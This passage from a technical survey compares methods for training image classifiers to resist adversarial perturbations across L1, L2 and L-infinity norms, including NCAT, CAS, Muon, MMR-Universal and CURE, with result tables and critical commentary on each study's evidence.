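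The pairing loss's contribution is harder to measure. The fine-tuning experiments used values of λ from 0.1 to 5, but not zero. The closest available comparison is with MAX, because RAMP without the pairing term is MAX on two norms. Starting from the L-infinity model, RAMP with λ = 0.5 beats MAX by 0.7 points. From the L1 model, both reach 41.5%, and from the L2 model, RAMP reaches 39.4%, 0.6 points below MAX.

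The pairing loss seems to help most when the starting model is strong in L-infinity. This fits its design, since the penalty applies to few images when the starting model has little robustness in the first norm, as the L2 model does. But RAMP uses APGD, while Croce and Hein trained MAX with ordinary PGD, so even the 0.7 points may come partly from a better attack.

The paper has no table showing the results of training from scratch without the pairing loss or without gradient projection. The single-norm test suggests that gradient projection adds a little clean and robust accuracy, and projection may account for much of RAMP's advantage over MAX in clean accuracy. Running MAX on two norms with APGD, first alone and then with each part added separately, would show whether it does.

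### Adding a penalty on correlated weights

In 2026, Jin and colleagues combined RAMP with S2O, which acts on a network's weights instead of its predictions. S2O is based on a PAC-Bayes bound, a type of theorem that limits how much worse a network can do on new data than on its training data. These bounds treat each weight as its learned value plus random noise.

Earlier bounds assumed that the noise in different weights was independent. Jin and colleagues allow it to be correlated, so their bound includes a correlation matrix *R* for each layer. The bound tightens as the determinant of *R* rises and as the largest eigenvalues of two related matrices fall, one for the rows of the layer's weights and one for the columns.

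For two weights with correlation *r*, the determinant of *R* is 1 − *r*² and its largest eigenvalue is 1 + |*r*|. At *r* = 0.5 these are 0.75 and 1.5, and at *r* = 0 both are 1, so the bound is better for uncorrelated weights. Because both quantities are slow to compute for a real layer, S2O instead reduces the sum of the squared entries of *R*, which is 2 + 2*r*² in this example. Jin and colleagues prove that this moves both quantities in the right direction when all the correlations in a matrix are equal, and they checked the relationship in simulations with 10,000 matrices of size 9 × 9.

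The trainer still has to estimate *R*. Near a minimum of the loss, the covariance of the noise is approximately the inverse of the loss's matrix of second derivatives. For one layer, that matrix splits approximately into two factors, one that depends on the layer's inputs and one that depends on how the loss responds to the layer's outputs. S2O uses only the input factor. It inverts the matrix of average products between pairs of input values, rescales the result into a correlation matrix, and penalises the squared entries for both clean and attacked images.

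None of this addresses the conflict between norms, and the bound covers only L2 perturbations. S2O might still help any kind of adversarial training by narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy. But RAMP's results at the usual radii vary by 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs, so the smaller of the two gains reported earlier, 0.4 points of union accuracy, could easily be noise.

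## Fewer attack steps and adaptive choice of attack

RAMP runs two multi-step attacks on every batch, and even E-AT runs one. Replacing a ten-step attack with a one-step attack cuts the forward and backward passes per batch from 11 of each to two of each. Using fewer steps could therefore save more computation than dropping a norm, but networks trained on one-step attacks often fail suddenly, especially in L1.

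### Catastrophic overfitting

The usual one-step L-infinity attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single PGD step as large as the full radius. It finds the worst perturbation if the loss is nearly linear inside the ball.

Training on FGSM can destroy that near-linearity. The network can reduce its training loss by curving the loss surface so that the gradient at each image leads to a point that doesn't fool it, while other points in the ball still do. Accuracy then stays high under the one-step attack but drops to almost zero under a multi-step attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) recount in *Make Some Noise* that adding random noise before the step at first seemed to prevent this, but the failure returned at larger radii.

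L1 is harder still, and Croce and Hein had already seen ordinary ten-step L1 training fail in this way. *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against l1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to the standard L1 step, which changes only the input values with the largest gradients. This makes the perturbations very sparse, and the network can learn to resist them while remaining vulnerable to L1 perturbations spread over more values.

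Their method, Fast-EG-L1, follows the gradient itself, as an L2 attack would, and then projects the result into an L1 ball:

$$\delta \leftarrow \Pi_{\epsilon_{\text{train}}}\!\left(\delta + \sqrt{\epsilon_1}\,\frac{\nabla \ell}{\|\nabla \ell\|_2}\right).$$

The training radius is twice the target radius, or 24 for a target of 12. If the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, and we ignore pixel limits and the starting noise, the projection leaves about a quarter of the 3,072 values changed. The steepest L1 step at radius 12 changes a few dozen values.

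Jiang and colleagues compared several ways of training on L1 attacks on CIFAR-10, testing with AutoAttack at radius 12:

| Training attack | L1 accuracy (%) | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, multi-step | 55.8 | 2.58 |
| FGSM with random start | 36.3 | 0.76 |
| NuAT, one step | 48.4 | 1.01 |
| Fast-EG-L1, one step | 50.3 | 0.67 |

Fast-EG-L1 takes about a quarter of the time of APGD training but scores 5.5 points lower. Much of its gain over FGSM depends on the larger training ball. With a training radius of 12, it reaches only 38.2%. This is consistent with the explanation, since projecting into a smaller ball also makes the perturbations sparser.

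L2 seems to be the safest norm for one-step training. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Adaptive Norm Selection Prevents Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, observed that at small radii catastrophic overfitting occurs mainly in L-infinity, not in L2. They prevent it by adjusting the training norm to how concentrated the gradient is. The L-infinity step keeps only the signs of the gradient and the L1 step keeps only its largest entries, so both discard information that an L2 step uses. This may be why both remedies borrow from L2.

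The problem is even worse for L0, which counts how many pixels change. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that one-step attacks change poorly chosen pixels and that the loss surface is rougher than for L1, L2 and L-infinity.

### NCAT: one step per batch for all three norms

Sriramanan, Gor and Feizi (2022), in *Toward Efficient Robust Training against Union of ℓp Threat Models*, were the first to train multi-norm robust models using only one-step attacks. Their method, Nuclear Curriculum Adversarial Training (NCAT), adds a smoothness penalty and gradually increases the perturbation radius.

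The penalty comes from NuAT, an earlier L-infinity method that also appears in the table above. Let *X* be a batch of images, *Y* their labels and *f*(*X*) the matrix of class scores, with one row per image. The attack looks for perturbations Δ that maximise

$$\ell(f(X+\Delta), Y) + \lambda\,\|f(X+\Delta) - f(X)\|_*,$$

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. The trainer then updates the weights to minimise

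$$\ell(f(X), Y) + \lambda\,\|f(X+\Delta) - f(X)\|_*.$$

The ordinary loss in the second formula uses clean images, so all the robustness has to come from the penalty, which discourages the network from changing its scores when an attacker changes the image.

The nuclear norm is also higher when the attacks in a batch vary. Suppose a batch has two images and two classes. If the attack raises the first class's score by 3 on both images, the rows of the difference matrix are (3, 0) and (3, 0), and the nuclear norm is about 4.2. If it raises a different class's score by 3 on each image, the rows are (3, 0) and (0, 3), and the nuclear norm is 6, although the total squared change is the same. Sriramanan and colleagues hoped this variety would make it harder for the network to overfit to one pattern of attack.

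In L1, it wasn't enough. The radius also has to start at zero and grow in a straight line until it reaches its full size for roughly the last ten epochs. In a 100-epoch run with a final L1 radius of 12, the radius is therefore about 6 at epoch 45. The penalty weight λ grows at the same rate. Training a ResNet-18 on L1 attacks alone, Sriramanan and colleagues found that both parts were necessary:

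| One-step L1 training | Clean (%) | L1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 89.9 | 0.0 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.8 | 32.5 |
| Nuclear-norm penalty, fixed radius | 92.8 | 1.2 |
| The same, stopped early | 81.2 | 36.1 |
| Nuclear-norm penalty, growing radius | 80.6 | 55.5 |

Adding the growing radius to FGSM without the penalty only delayed the collapse. The measured curvature of the loss surface rose by several orders of magnitude when FGSM training failed, which fits the usual explanation. But low curvature did not guarantee that training would succeed, since NuAT's curvature was about as low as NCAT's until NuAT failed near epoch 50.

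Jiang and colleagues got 48.4% from NuAT in L1, far above the 36.1% it reached here even with early stopping. They may have used different settings or saved a different checkpoint.

Sriramanan and colleagues also derive the best single L1 step when pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The attacker sorts the values by gradient size and pushes each in turn to 0 or 1 until the budget runs out. This is the kind of sparse step that Jiang and colleagues blame for the failures. In practice, NCAT starts from random noise on the whole image, adds a scaled gradient and projects the result into the L1 ball, so it is closer to Fast-EG-L1 than one would expect from the derivation.

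To cover several norms, NCAT alternates between L1 and L-infinity batches and never attacks in L2. It also keeps a running average of the network's weights and uses the averaged network for testing, which reduces any bias towards the norm of the most recent batches.

### Accuracy and cost beside the ten-step methods

The CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 are below. NCAT+ is NCAT with a larger λ. The accuracies of the other methods come from Croce and Hein. The last column gives the estimated number of forward and backward passes per training image over the whole run, with 100 epochs for NCAT and 80 for the others.

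| Method | Clean | L-infinity | L1 | Union | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E-AT, uniform | 82.2 | 42.7 | 53.6 | 42.4 | 1,760 |
| MSD | 81.1 | 44.9 | 49.5 | 43.9 | 3,360 |
| MAX | 80.4 | 45.7 | 48.6 | 44.0 | 4,960 |
| NCAT | 80.3 | 46.0 | 46.9 | 42.6 | 700 |
| NCAT+ | 77.5 | 46.1 | 48.4 | 43.7 | 700 |

NCAT roughly matches E-AT's union accuracy with about 40% of the computation, but its clean accuracy is 1.9 points lower. NCAT+ comes within 0.3 points of MAX's union accuracy with a seventh of the computation, but its clean accuracy is 2.9 points lower.

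NCAT cuts the attack from ten steps to one, but training is less than ten times as fast because NCAT also processes the clean images, both in the attack and in the weight update. It needs about seven passes per batch, compared with 22 for a ten-step attack in one norm. Timings by Jiang and colleagues support this estimate. In their L1 runs, NuAT, which takes as much compute as NCAT, was 2.6 times as fast as APGD.

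Sriramanan and colleagues overstate the saving when they compare attack steps. They list 50 steps for MSD, the number Maini and colleagues originally used, but the accuracies they list with it come from Croce and Hein's ten-step version. They also describe E-AT as fine-tuning a robust model, although the accuracies they quote for it come from training from scratch.

NCAT falls further behind on a WideResNet-28-10, with a union accuracy of 44.6%, compared with 46.4% for E-AT, 46.9% for MSD and 47.4% for MAX. The larger network adds only 2.0 points to NCAT's result, while E-AT and MAX gain 4.0 and 3.4 points respectively. Croce and Hein also switched to the TRADES loss for the larger network, so size may not explain all of the gain for E-AT and MAX.

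Robust accuracy after one-step training needs checking, because a network that has overfitted can also make the attacks used to test it less effective. Sriramanan and colleagues checked for this in several ways. Accuracy fell steadily to zero as they enlarged the test radii, and the gradient-free Square Attack reduced accuracy less than the gradient-based attacks did, as expected when a network's gradients are usable. An attack that maximised NCAT's own training objective was much weaker than AutoAttack. Five runs gave a mean union accuracy of 42.5% with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and none collapsed.

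The penalty may matter more than the choice of norms. When trained on L1 alone, NCAT has 38.0% accuracy against L-infinity attacks, compared with 22.1% for a network trained on ten-step L1 attacks. NCAT's L1 accuracy is lower (55.9% compared with 59.5%), but its union accuracy is almost 16 points higher.

On ImageNet-100, the L2 radius was 1200/255, or about 4.7, with the usual L1 and L-infinity radii. The convex hull of the L1 and L-infinity balls only guarantees an L2 radius of 2, so the geometry doesn't justify leaving L2 attacks out of training. NCAT still had 41.9% L2 accuracy on a ResNet-18, but L2 was its weakest norm, behind L-infinity at 45.7% and L1 at 46.8%. Union accuracy was 41.5%. A run that included L2 attacks would show how much omitting them lowers accuracy.

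### How often to attack in each norm

With only one attack per batch, the trainer has to decide how to divide the batches. Sriramanan and colleagues tried four alternatives on the ResNet-18:

| Choice of attack | Clean | Union |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity in 40% of batches | 80.9 | 42.4 |
| L-infinity in 50% (standard NCAT) | 80.5 | 42.5 |
| L-infinity in 60% | 80.1 | 42.0 |
| Shares adjusted from validation results | 79.9 | 39.2 |
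| One step in all three norms, every batch | 79.1 | 40.4 |

Raising the share of L-infinity training in NCAT from 40% to 60% increases L-infinity accuracy from 44.7% to 46.5% but lowers L1 accuracy from 48.8% to 45.1%. The extra L-infinity training doesn't help NCAT because its L1 accuracy is already almost as low as its L-infinity accuracy. E-AT might still benefit, since its L1 accuracy is about ten points higher than its L-infinity accuracy.

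The adaptive rule did worst. It gave more training to norms with a high loss on held-out images, but the trainer measured that loss with attacks that had not always converged. A weak attack makes a norm look safer than it is, so the rule trains on it too little. E-AT's error-based sampling of norms carries a similar risk, though its ten-step attacks converge better.

### Choosing attacks with a bandit

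*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different signal to choose attacks. Its method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), treats the choice as a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player repeatedly chooses among options ("arms") with unknown rewards and learns only about the arm chosen. Each arm is an attack, and its reward is how much training on it improves robustness.

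Of the 21 arms, three are the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, one limits changes by a learned measure of visual similarity, and 17 alter the picture in other ways, such as adding snow, fog, blur or JPEG artefacts. The user chooses a weight *w* for each attack. For CIFAR-10, the three norm attacks have weight 6 and the others weight 1.

The reward has two parts. The first is the recent downward slope of the logarithm of the attack's own loss, multiplied by its weight. The second covers side effects on other attacks. When attack *k* comes up again after a gap, the trainer compares its loss with the previous one and shares the credit among the attacks used in between:

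$$R_v^{\text{tradeoff}} = \sum_{k \ne v} w_k \cdot \frac{n_{v,k}}{\sum_j n_{j,k}} \cdot \log \frac{L_k^{\text{previous}}}{L_k^{\text{current}}},$$

where *n*ᵥ,ₖ counts the batches in the gap that used attack *v*. None of this takes extra attacks, because the trainer has already computed all these losses. But each loss comes from a different batch, so part of every change is chance.

For exploration, CAS adds a bonus to attacks that it has used rarely. With *N*ᵥ for the number of times attack *v* has come up and *N* for the total, its score is

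$$\exp(\alpha R_v) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{N_v}}.$$

The probability of choosing an attack is proportional to its score times its weight.

In an invented example, the L1 loss has fallen steadily from 1.50 to 1.35 over the last 100 batches, which gives a slope reward of 0.006. Since the last L-infinity batch, the L-infinity loss has fallen from 1.80 to 1.75, and a quarter of the batches in between used L1. L1's share of the credit is therefore 6 × 0.25 × 0.028 = 0.042. With α = 10, the first term of the score is about 1.63. If 150 of 1,000 batches have used L1, the bonus is 0.30 and the total score is 1.93. An equally common attack with no reward scores 1.30.

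E-AT chooses attacks based on how high the error is for each one, whereas CAS uses how fast the loss is falling, for that attack and for the others. If the network cannot learn to resist some attack, E-AT keeps using many batches on that attack, while CAS moves most of them to attacks where training helps. CAS's approach makes sense for raising average accuracy, but E-AT's signal is better for union accuracy, because the hardest attack sets the limit.

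Wang and colleagues justify frequent switching with a bound on how far the weights can safely move while training on one attack. For a weight change of length ‖Δθ‖, the average loss over two attacks changes by at most about

$$-\|\nabla R\|\,\|\Delta\theta\|\cos\psi + \tfrac{1}{2}\lambda_{\max}\|\Delta\theta\|^2,$$

where ∇*R* is the gradient of the average loss, ψ is its angle to the gradient of the attack in use, and λ_max measures curvature. The first term grows with distance and the second with its square, so a long enough run on one attack can undo the gain. The same argument supports SAT and E-AT, which also switch often. Their convergence proof covers those methods too, but it assumes a strongly convex loss, which deep networks do not have.

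They fine-tuned small ResNets for ten epochs on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. The CIFAR-10 accuracies are means of five runs, and the times are averages over the three datasets:

| Method | Clean | Mean of three norms | Mean of 18 other attacks | Weighted mean | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 82.9 | 54.0 | 48.5 | 51.2 | 40 |
| SAT | 84.6 | 53.8 | 49.0 | 51.4 | 40 |
| E-AT rule | 83.6 | 52.9 | 50.1 | 51.5 | 40 |
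| CAS | 85.3 | 52.9 | 50.7 | 51.8 | 40 |
| AVG | 84.6 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 51.5 | 787 |
| PCGrad | 84.4 | 53.8 | 50.4 | 52.1 | 797 |

PCGrad computes the gradients for all the attacks and removes the parts that conflict. It takes 20 times as long as CAS and scores 0.3 points higher.

On CIFAR-10, the bandit does little better than simpler ways of drawing the attack. Its weighted mean is 0.3 points above that of E-AT's rule, which is about the spread between runs, and its mean over the three norms is 0.9 points below SAT's. Reducing α from 10 to 1, which makes the rewards almost irrelevant, lowers the weighted mean by only 0.1 points. The gain is clearer on SVHN, where the bandit reaches 57.8% and E-AT's rule reaches 56.3%. CAS also has the highest clean accuracy on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues report averages rather than union accuracy, so their results don't show whether a bandit would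 help against an attacker who chooses the norm.

### Changing the optimiser

Multi-norm robustness depends on the optimiser, which turns gradients into weight updates, as well as on the attack schedule. In *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared optimisers using APGD attacks, with one norm, L1 or L-infinity, drawn for each batch.

Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the weights along the gradient, usually with momentum. AdamW rescales the update separately for each weight. Muon treats each layer's update as a matrix and sets all its singular values to about 1. If momentum would move a layer by 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, Muon moves it by about 1 in both.

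Yan and colleagues prove that this limits how large a layer's weights can grow, and therefore how much a perturbation can change the output. A layer's largest singular value can't exceed about 1 divided by the weight decay, unless it started above that. With their weight decay of 0.0005, the limit is 2,000 per layer, and the bound for the whole network is the product of the layers' limits. That bound is far too loose to explain any measured robustness, and they describe it as a structural property, not a tight certificate.

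Each cell below gives union accuracy at the checkpoint with the best L-infinity robustness, then at the end of training. ViT-B and ViT-L are vision transformers:

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 40.4, 35.1 | 36.5, 32.4 | 39.3, 37.8 |
| WideResNet-34-10, CIFAR-10 | 37.7, 31.4 | 37.2, 35.0 | 37.9, 37.1 |
| WideResNet-34-20, CIFAR-10 | 36.5, 33.3 | 34.7, 34.6 | 39.2, 11.1 |
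| ViT-B, CIFAR-10 | 29.6, 24.8 | 12.0, 13.5 | 27.0, 19.2 |
| ViT-L, CIFAR-10 | 32.5, 26.6 | 11.2, 10.6 | 28.2, 21.6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 20.2, 7.8 | 2.5, 6.4 | 16.2, 2.5 |

The choice of optimiser clearly matters, since AdamW nearly fails on the transformers and on ImageNet. Muon's advantage over SGD is much less certain. At the best checkpoint, Muon leads SGD by 2.6 points on the largest WideResNet but trails it by up to 4.3 points on the transformers and ImageNet.

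The SGD baseline also looks weak. Its union accuracy falls as the convolutional networks get larger, whereas Croce and Hein found that, with E-AT, a WideResNet improved on a ResNet-18 by four points. Yan and colleagues started the CIFAR-10 convolutional networks at a learning rate of 1.0, ten times NCAT's maximum, and better tuning might remove Muon's lead. On ImageNet, they tested only 2,000 images and found Muon sensitive to the learning rate.

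Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) gave a larger gain. It computes the gradient after shifting the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss, which favours solutions where small weight changes raise the loss only a little. On the WideResNet-34-10, it reached 40.6% union accuracy, 2.9 points above SGD, and ended training at 40.5%. SAM needs a second gradient for each update, but this adds little training time when the attack already needs ten gradients. In L2 training on the same network, SAM took 12% longer than Muon.

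Muon's 11.1% on the WideResNet-34-20 is due entirely to L1 attacks. Between the best checkpoint and the last, L1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%, while L-infinity accuracy fell by only two points and clean accuracy rose by ten. Yan and colleagues call this robust overfitting, the gradual loss of test robustness late in training, and recommend stopping early. But because only L1 accuracy collapsed, this looks more like catastrophic overfitting to the ten-step L1 attack used in training. Measuring accuracy on test images under that same attack would distinguish the two, because it would stay high only if the network had learned to defeat that specific attack.

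## Certified bounds and attacks not used in training

Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because perturbations it didn't try might still change the network's prediction. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a given radius changes the prediction for a particular image.

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verification program proves that no perturbation within the allowed size changes the prediction. The true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack. An image without a proof may still be safe, because the program's bounds may be too loose to show it.

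### Certifying every norm through L1 and L-infinity

Croce and Hein built their certified training method, MMR-Universal, on the convex-hull theorem. The method enlarges the region around each training image in which a ReLU network is affine.

Each side of the region is a hyperplane where one unit switches on or off. Inside the region, the unit's input is an affine function of the image, with weights *w* and some value *v* at the image itself. The hyperplane is therefore |*v*|/‖*w*‖∞ away in L1 and |*v*|/‖*w*‖₁ away in L-infinity. With *d*₁ and *d*∞ for these distances, the penalty on the *k* nearest sides is

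$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\left[\lambda_1 \max\!\left(0,\, 1-\frac{d_{1,i}}{\gamma_1}\right) + \lambda_\infty \max\!\left(0,\, 1-\frac{d_{\infty,i}}{\gamma_\infty}\right)\right].$$

A second term of the same form applies to the distance to the decision boundaries, which counts as negative if the image is misclassified. The targets γ₁ and γ∞ are usually one to two times the test radii.

In an invented example, a unit has weights (0.3, −0.2, 0.1, 0) and value 0.6, and the target distances are 4 in L1 and 0.5 in L-infinity. The unit's hyperplane is 0.6/0.3 = 2 away in L1, half the target, so the L1 penalty is 0.5. It is 0.6/0.6 = 1 away in L-infinity, beyond the target, so there is no L-infinity penalty.

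*k* starts at 20% of the hidden units and falls to 5%. Penalising many sides at once enlarges the region faster and helps the verification programs, which work best when few units can switch within the radius.

Croce and Hein tested networks with two convolutional layers and one layer of 100 hidden units. They ran existing verification programs in each norm separately, so the L2 certificates don't rely on the hull theorem. The CIFAR-10 radii were 2 for L1, 0.1 for L2 and 2/255 for L-infinity. The table converts their error rates to accuracies, in percent, with union accuracies on 1,000 images:

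| Dataset | Training | Clean | Union, under attack | Union, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MAX | 99.2 | 95.1 | 0 |
| MNIST | MMR-Universal | 97.0 | 87.6 | 79.2 |
| German traffic signs | MAX | 91.2 | 54.8 | 0 |
| German traffic signs | MMR-Universal | 84.0 | 48.4 | 47.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | MAX | 64.6 | 42.9 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | MMR-Universal | 53.0 | 36.2 | 35.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the two bounds for MMR-Universal are less than a percentage point apart, so its robustness on these images is known almost exactly. The MAX network is probably more robust, but this has not been proved. The programs certified 23.2% of its images for L-infinity and 11.8% for L2, but none for L1, so its certified union accuracy is zero.

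MMR-Universal's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 46.4% in L2, compared with 36.6% in L1 and 36.2% in L-infinity, although its penalty doesn't include L2. Certified accuracy is also highest in L2 on the other datasets. Unlike the earlier measurements of L2 robustness, these certified figures don't depend on attack strength. However, the penalty pushes the network towards being affine around each image, and Croce and Hein chose radii for which the hull covers the L2 ball. The result therefore confirms the theory where its assumptions nearly hold, but is weaker evidence about a large E-AT network.

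Certificates for one norm transferred poorly to others, even when robustness under attack transferred well. One network was certified in L-infinity on 95.6% of MNIST images and in L2 on none, but its accuracy under L2 attacks was still 97.2%.

### Certified training on L2 and L-infinity

Jiang, Cheung and Singh (2024) applied RAMP's ideas to certified training in *Towards Universal Certified Robustness with Multi-Norm Training*. They call their method, CURE, the first multi-norm framework for certified training, although MMR-Universal came earlier.

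CURE uses interval bound propagation, which replaces each number in the network with a range. Suppose two input values lie in [0.4, 0.6] and [0.1, 0.3]. One unit adds them, giving [0.5, 0.9], and another subtracts the second from the first, giving [0.1, 0.5]. If the correct class's lead is the first unit minus the second, the method computes a range of [0, 0.8] for it. The lead actually equals twice the second input, so it lies in [0.2, 0.6]. The computed range is valid but wider, because the method does not account for both units depending on the same inputs, and it just fails to certify the image because it includes 0.

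The training loss applies these bounds to the class scores *o*, where *y* is the correct class and the bar marks an upper bound:

$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne y} e^{\,\overline{o_i - o_y}}\Big).$$

Bounds over the whole ball are often too loose to train on. CURE therefore follows an earlier method, SABR, which first attacks the image and then computes bounds for a small box around the result. Because that box doesn't cover the whole ball, these bounds don't prove that the network is robust, so Jiang and colleagues certify the finished network with a separate program, α,β-CROWN.

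For L2, the box is only 0.00001 times as wide as the allowed range, so the loss is almost the same as in adversarial training. Yet their L2 training reached 56.6% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 10.2% for ordinary PGD training. Because the box is so small, much of that gap probably comes from other settings, such as the penalty on large weights.

CURE trains on L2 and L-infinity and leaves out L1. This is sensible at its CIFAR-10 radii (1 for L1, 0.5 for L2 and 8/255 for L-infinity), because robustness in L1 and L-infinity would guarantee an L2 radius of only 0.18, even for an affine classifier.

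Bound alignment is the certified version of RAMP's pairing loss. For each image, the trainer turns the bounds on each wrong class's lead over the correct class into a probability distribution, once for L2 and once for L-infinity. It then penalises the divergence between the two distributions, but only on images whose bounds in the first norm already give the correct class. The objective also includes a MAX-style loss on the worse of the two norms. When training from scratch, CURE also uses RAMP's gradient projection to mix in updates from ordinary training once the radii reach full size.

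The table gives certified accuracy for a seven-layer convolutional network, in percent. The last column is for MNIST at radii of 2, 1 and 0.3:

| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union | Union, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity only | 51.8 | 36.3 | 6.0 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 38.5 |
| Average of both losses | 51.3 | 23.9 | 34.0 | 38.6 | 21.4 | 50.3 |
| Half of each batch per norm | 53.0 | 28.9 | 28.0 | 34.6 | 24.0 | 50.3 |
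| Worse of both losses | 51.5 | 33.9 | 19.5 | 21.6 | 16.8 | 46.5 |
| CURE, from scratch | 49.5 | 34.2 | 28.1 | 32.0 | 26.3 | 70.5 |
| CURE, fine-tuned | 40.2 | 30.2 | 30.8 | 34.8 | 29.3 | 63.2 |

(The averaging and half-batch methods have identical MNIST figures in every column of the paper, which is probably a copying error. The abstract says that CURE improves union robustness "to 32.0%" on MNIST and 25.8% on CIFAR-10, but these are the gains over L-infinity training.)

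Fine-tuning starts from the L-infinity model and takes a fifth of the usual epochs. On CIFAR-10 it has the highest union accuracy, but its clean accuracy is 9.3 points lower than after training from scratch. Jiang and colleagues certified 1,000 images, so chance could explain much of the three-point lead in union accuracy.

CURE helps less in other settings. At smaller CIFAR-10 radii, including 2/255 for L-infinity, training on L-infinity alone gives 60.3% union accuracy, compared with 61.2% for CURE trained from scratch and 59.7% for CURE fine-tuning. On Tiny-ImageNet, splitting each batch between the norms gives 23.5% and CURE gives 18.2%, though the test used only 170 images.

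The MNIST experiments measure the separate effects of bound alignment and gradient projection, which the RAMP paper does not. Bound alignment raised union accuracy from 46.5% to 51.6%, and adding gradient projection raised it to 70.5%. Most of the gain therefore came from projection, which adds only 4% to 9% to the time per epoch. But the experiments cover only one dataset, apparently with one run per setting, and don't control for the smaller weight updates that projection also causes.

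The reported epoch times imply that, on CIFAR-10 with one GPU, CURE takes about 20 hours from scratch and 4 hours for fine-tuning. On MNIST, fine-tuning takes about 2.3 hours even including the time to train the L-infinity model first, compared with 3.0 hours from scratch. E-AT differs in that its epochs are no slower than single-norm ones.

Certified training has improved since MMR-Universal. At the same L-infinity radius of 2/255, certified L-infinity accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 36.2% to 61.2%, though the later result used a deeper network. But CURE's largest L1 radius on CIFAR-10 is 1, a twelfth of the usual radius, so its certificates give little information about robustness to the L1 attacks that E-AT and RAMP resist.

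Jiang and colleagues also certified their networks against changes that no norm ball describes. On CIFAR-10, both single-norm models had 0% certified accuracy against an attacker who controls a 2 × 2 patch, compared with 10.1% for CURE trained from scratch and 16.0% for a model trained by splitting each batch between the norms. For rotations and other geometric changes, average certified accuracy was 28.1% for the L-infinity model, 32.9% for CURE and 34.9% for a model trained on the average of the two norms' losses. Training on two norms helped in these tests, but the best results came from training without CURE's additions.

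### Attacks outside the three norms

Larger networks have no such certificates, so their developers test them with attacks left out of training. Croce and Hein tried eight of these on WideResNet-28-10 models for CIFAR-10. A sparse attack changed up to 18 pixels by any amount, and two others controlled a 5 × 5 patch or a one-pixel frame around the picture. The remaining five searched for the most damaging pattern of fog, snow, striped "Gabor" noise, elastic distortion or JPEG artefacts. "All" is the share of 1,000 images that survived every attack:

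| Trained with | Sparse | Patch | Frame | JPEG | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Elastic | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 7.3 | 21.6 | 26.2 | 5.1 | 36.0 | 35.9 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 2.0 |
| L2 | 13.2 | 25.0 | 17.7 | 14.0 | 44.9 | 22.1 | 43.5 | 56.6 | 4.5 |
| L1 | 40.9 | 41.3 | 21.1 | 25.5 | 35.6 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 53.3 | 8.6 |
| MAX | 35.1 | 34.6 | 32.7 | 33.5 | 34.5 | 35.0 | 53.4 | 58.5 | 15.3 |
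| E-AT | 39.5 | 37.7 | 30.5 | 38.7 | 34.8 | 33.4 | 50.2 | 58.6 | 15.9 |

The L1 model does best against sparse changes and patches, which alter a few pixels strongly. The L-infinity model does better against snow and Gabor noise, which spread over the picture. E-AT comes within four points of the better of the two under every attack and beats both under frames and JPEG. Its accuracy against all eight attacks together is higher because it has no weakness as severe as theirs.

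E-AT beats MAX by six images, which could easily be chance. It beats the L1 model by much more, and it also beats PAT, a perceptually trained model meant to resist unseen attacks, which reaches 8.0%. Still, at least one of the eight attacks succeeds against E-AT on 84% of the images.

Jiang and Singh ran a similar test, also on WideResNet-28-10, with six attacks:

| Trained with | Sparse | Fog | Snow | Gabor | Elastic | JPEG | All |
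|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 55.5 | 44.7 | 32.9 | 53.8 | 56.6 | 33.4 | 19.1 |
| L2 | 67.5 | 48.7 | 26.1 | 44.1 | 53.2 | 45.4 | 16.2 |
| L1 | 79.0 | 41.4 | 22.9 | 40.5 | 48.9 | 48.4 | 12.8 |
| E-AT | 58.5 | 35.9 | 35.3 | 50.7 | 55.7 | 60.3 | 21.9 |
| MAX | 56.2 | 42.9 | 35.4 | 49.8 | 57.8 | 55.7 | 24.4 |
| RAMP | 55.5 | 40.5 | 40.2 | 52.9 | 60.3 | 56.1 | 26.1 |

RAMP's 26.1% can't be compared with E-AT's 15.9% in the earlier test. Jiang and Singh left out patches and frames, halved the sparse attack to nine pixels and the JPEG budget to 0.125, and listed a fog budget of 12 instead of 128. E-AT's accuracies in the two studies differ by at most three points for snow, Gabor noise and elastic distortion, where the budgets match, but its accuracy under JPEG attacks is 60.3% in one study and 38.7% in the other.

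The budgets also affect the ranking. The L1 model is the best single-norm model in the first test and the worst in the second, which has weaker sparse attacks and no patches. Croce and Hein searched for budgets at which the models differed in robustness, so the scores are meaningful only for those budgets.

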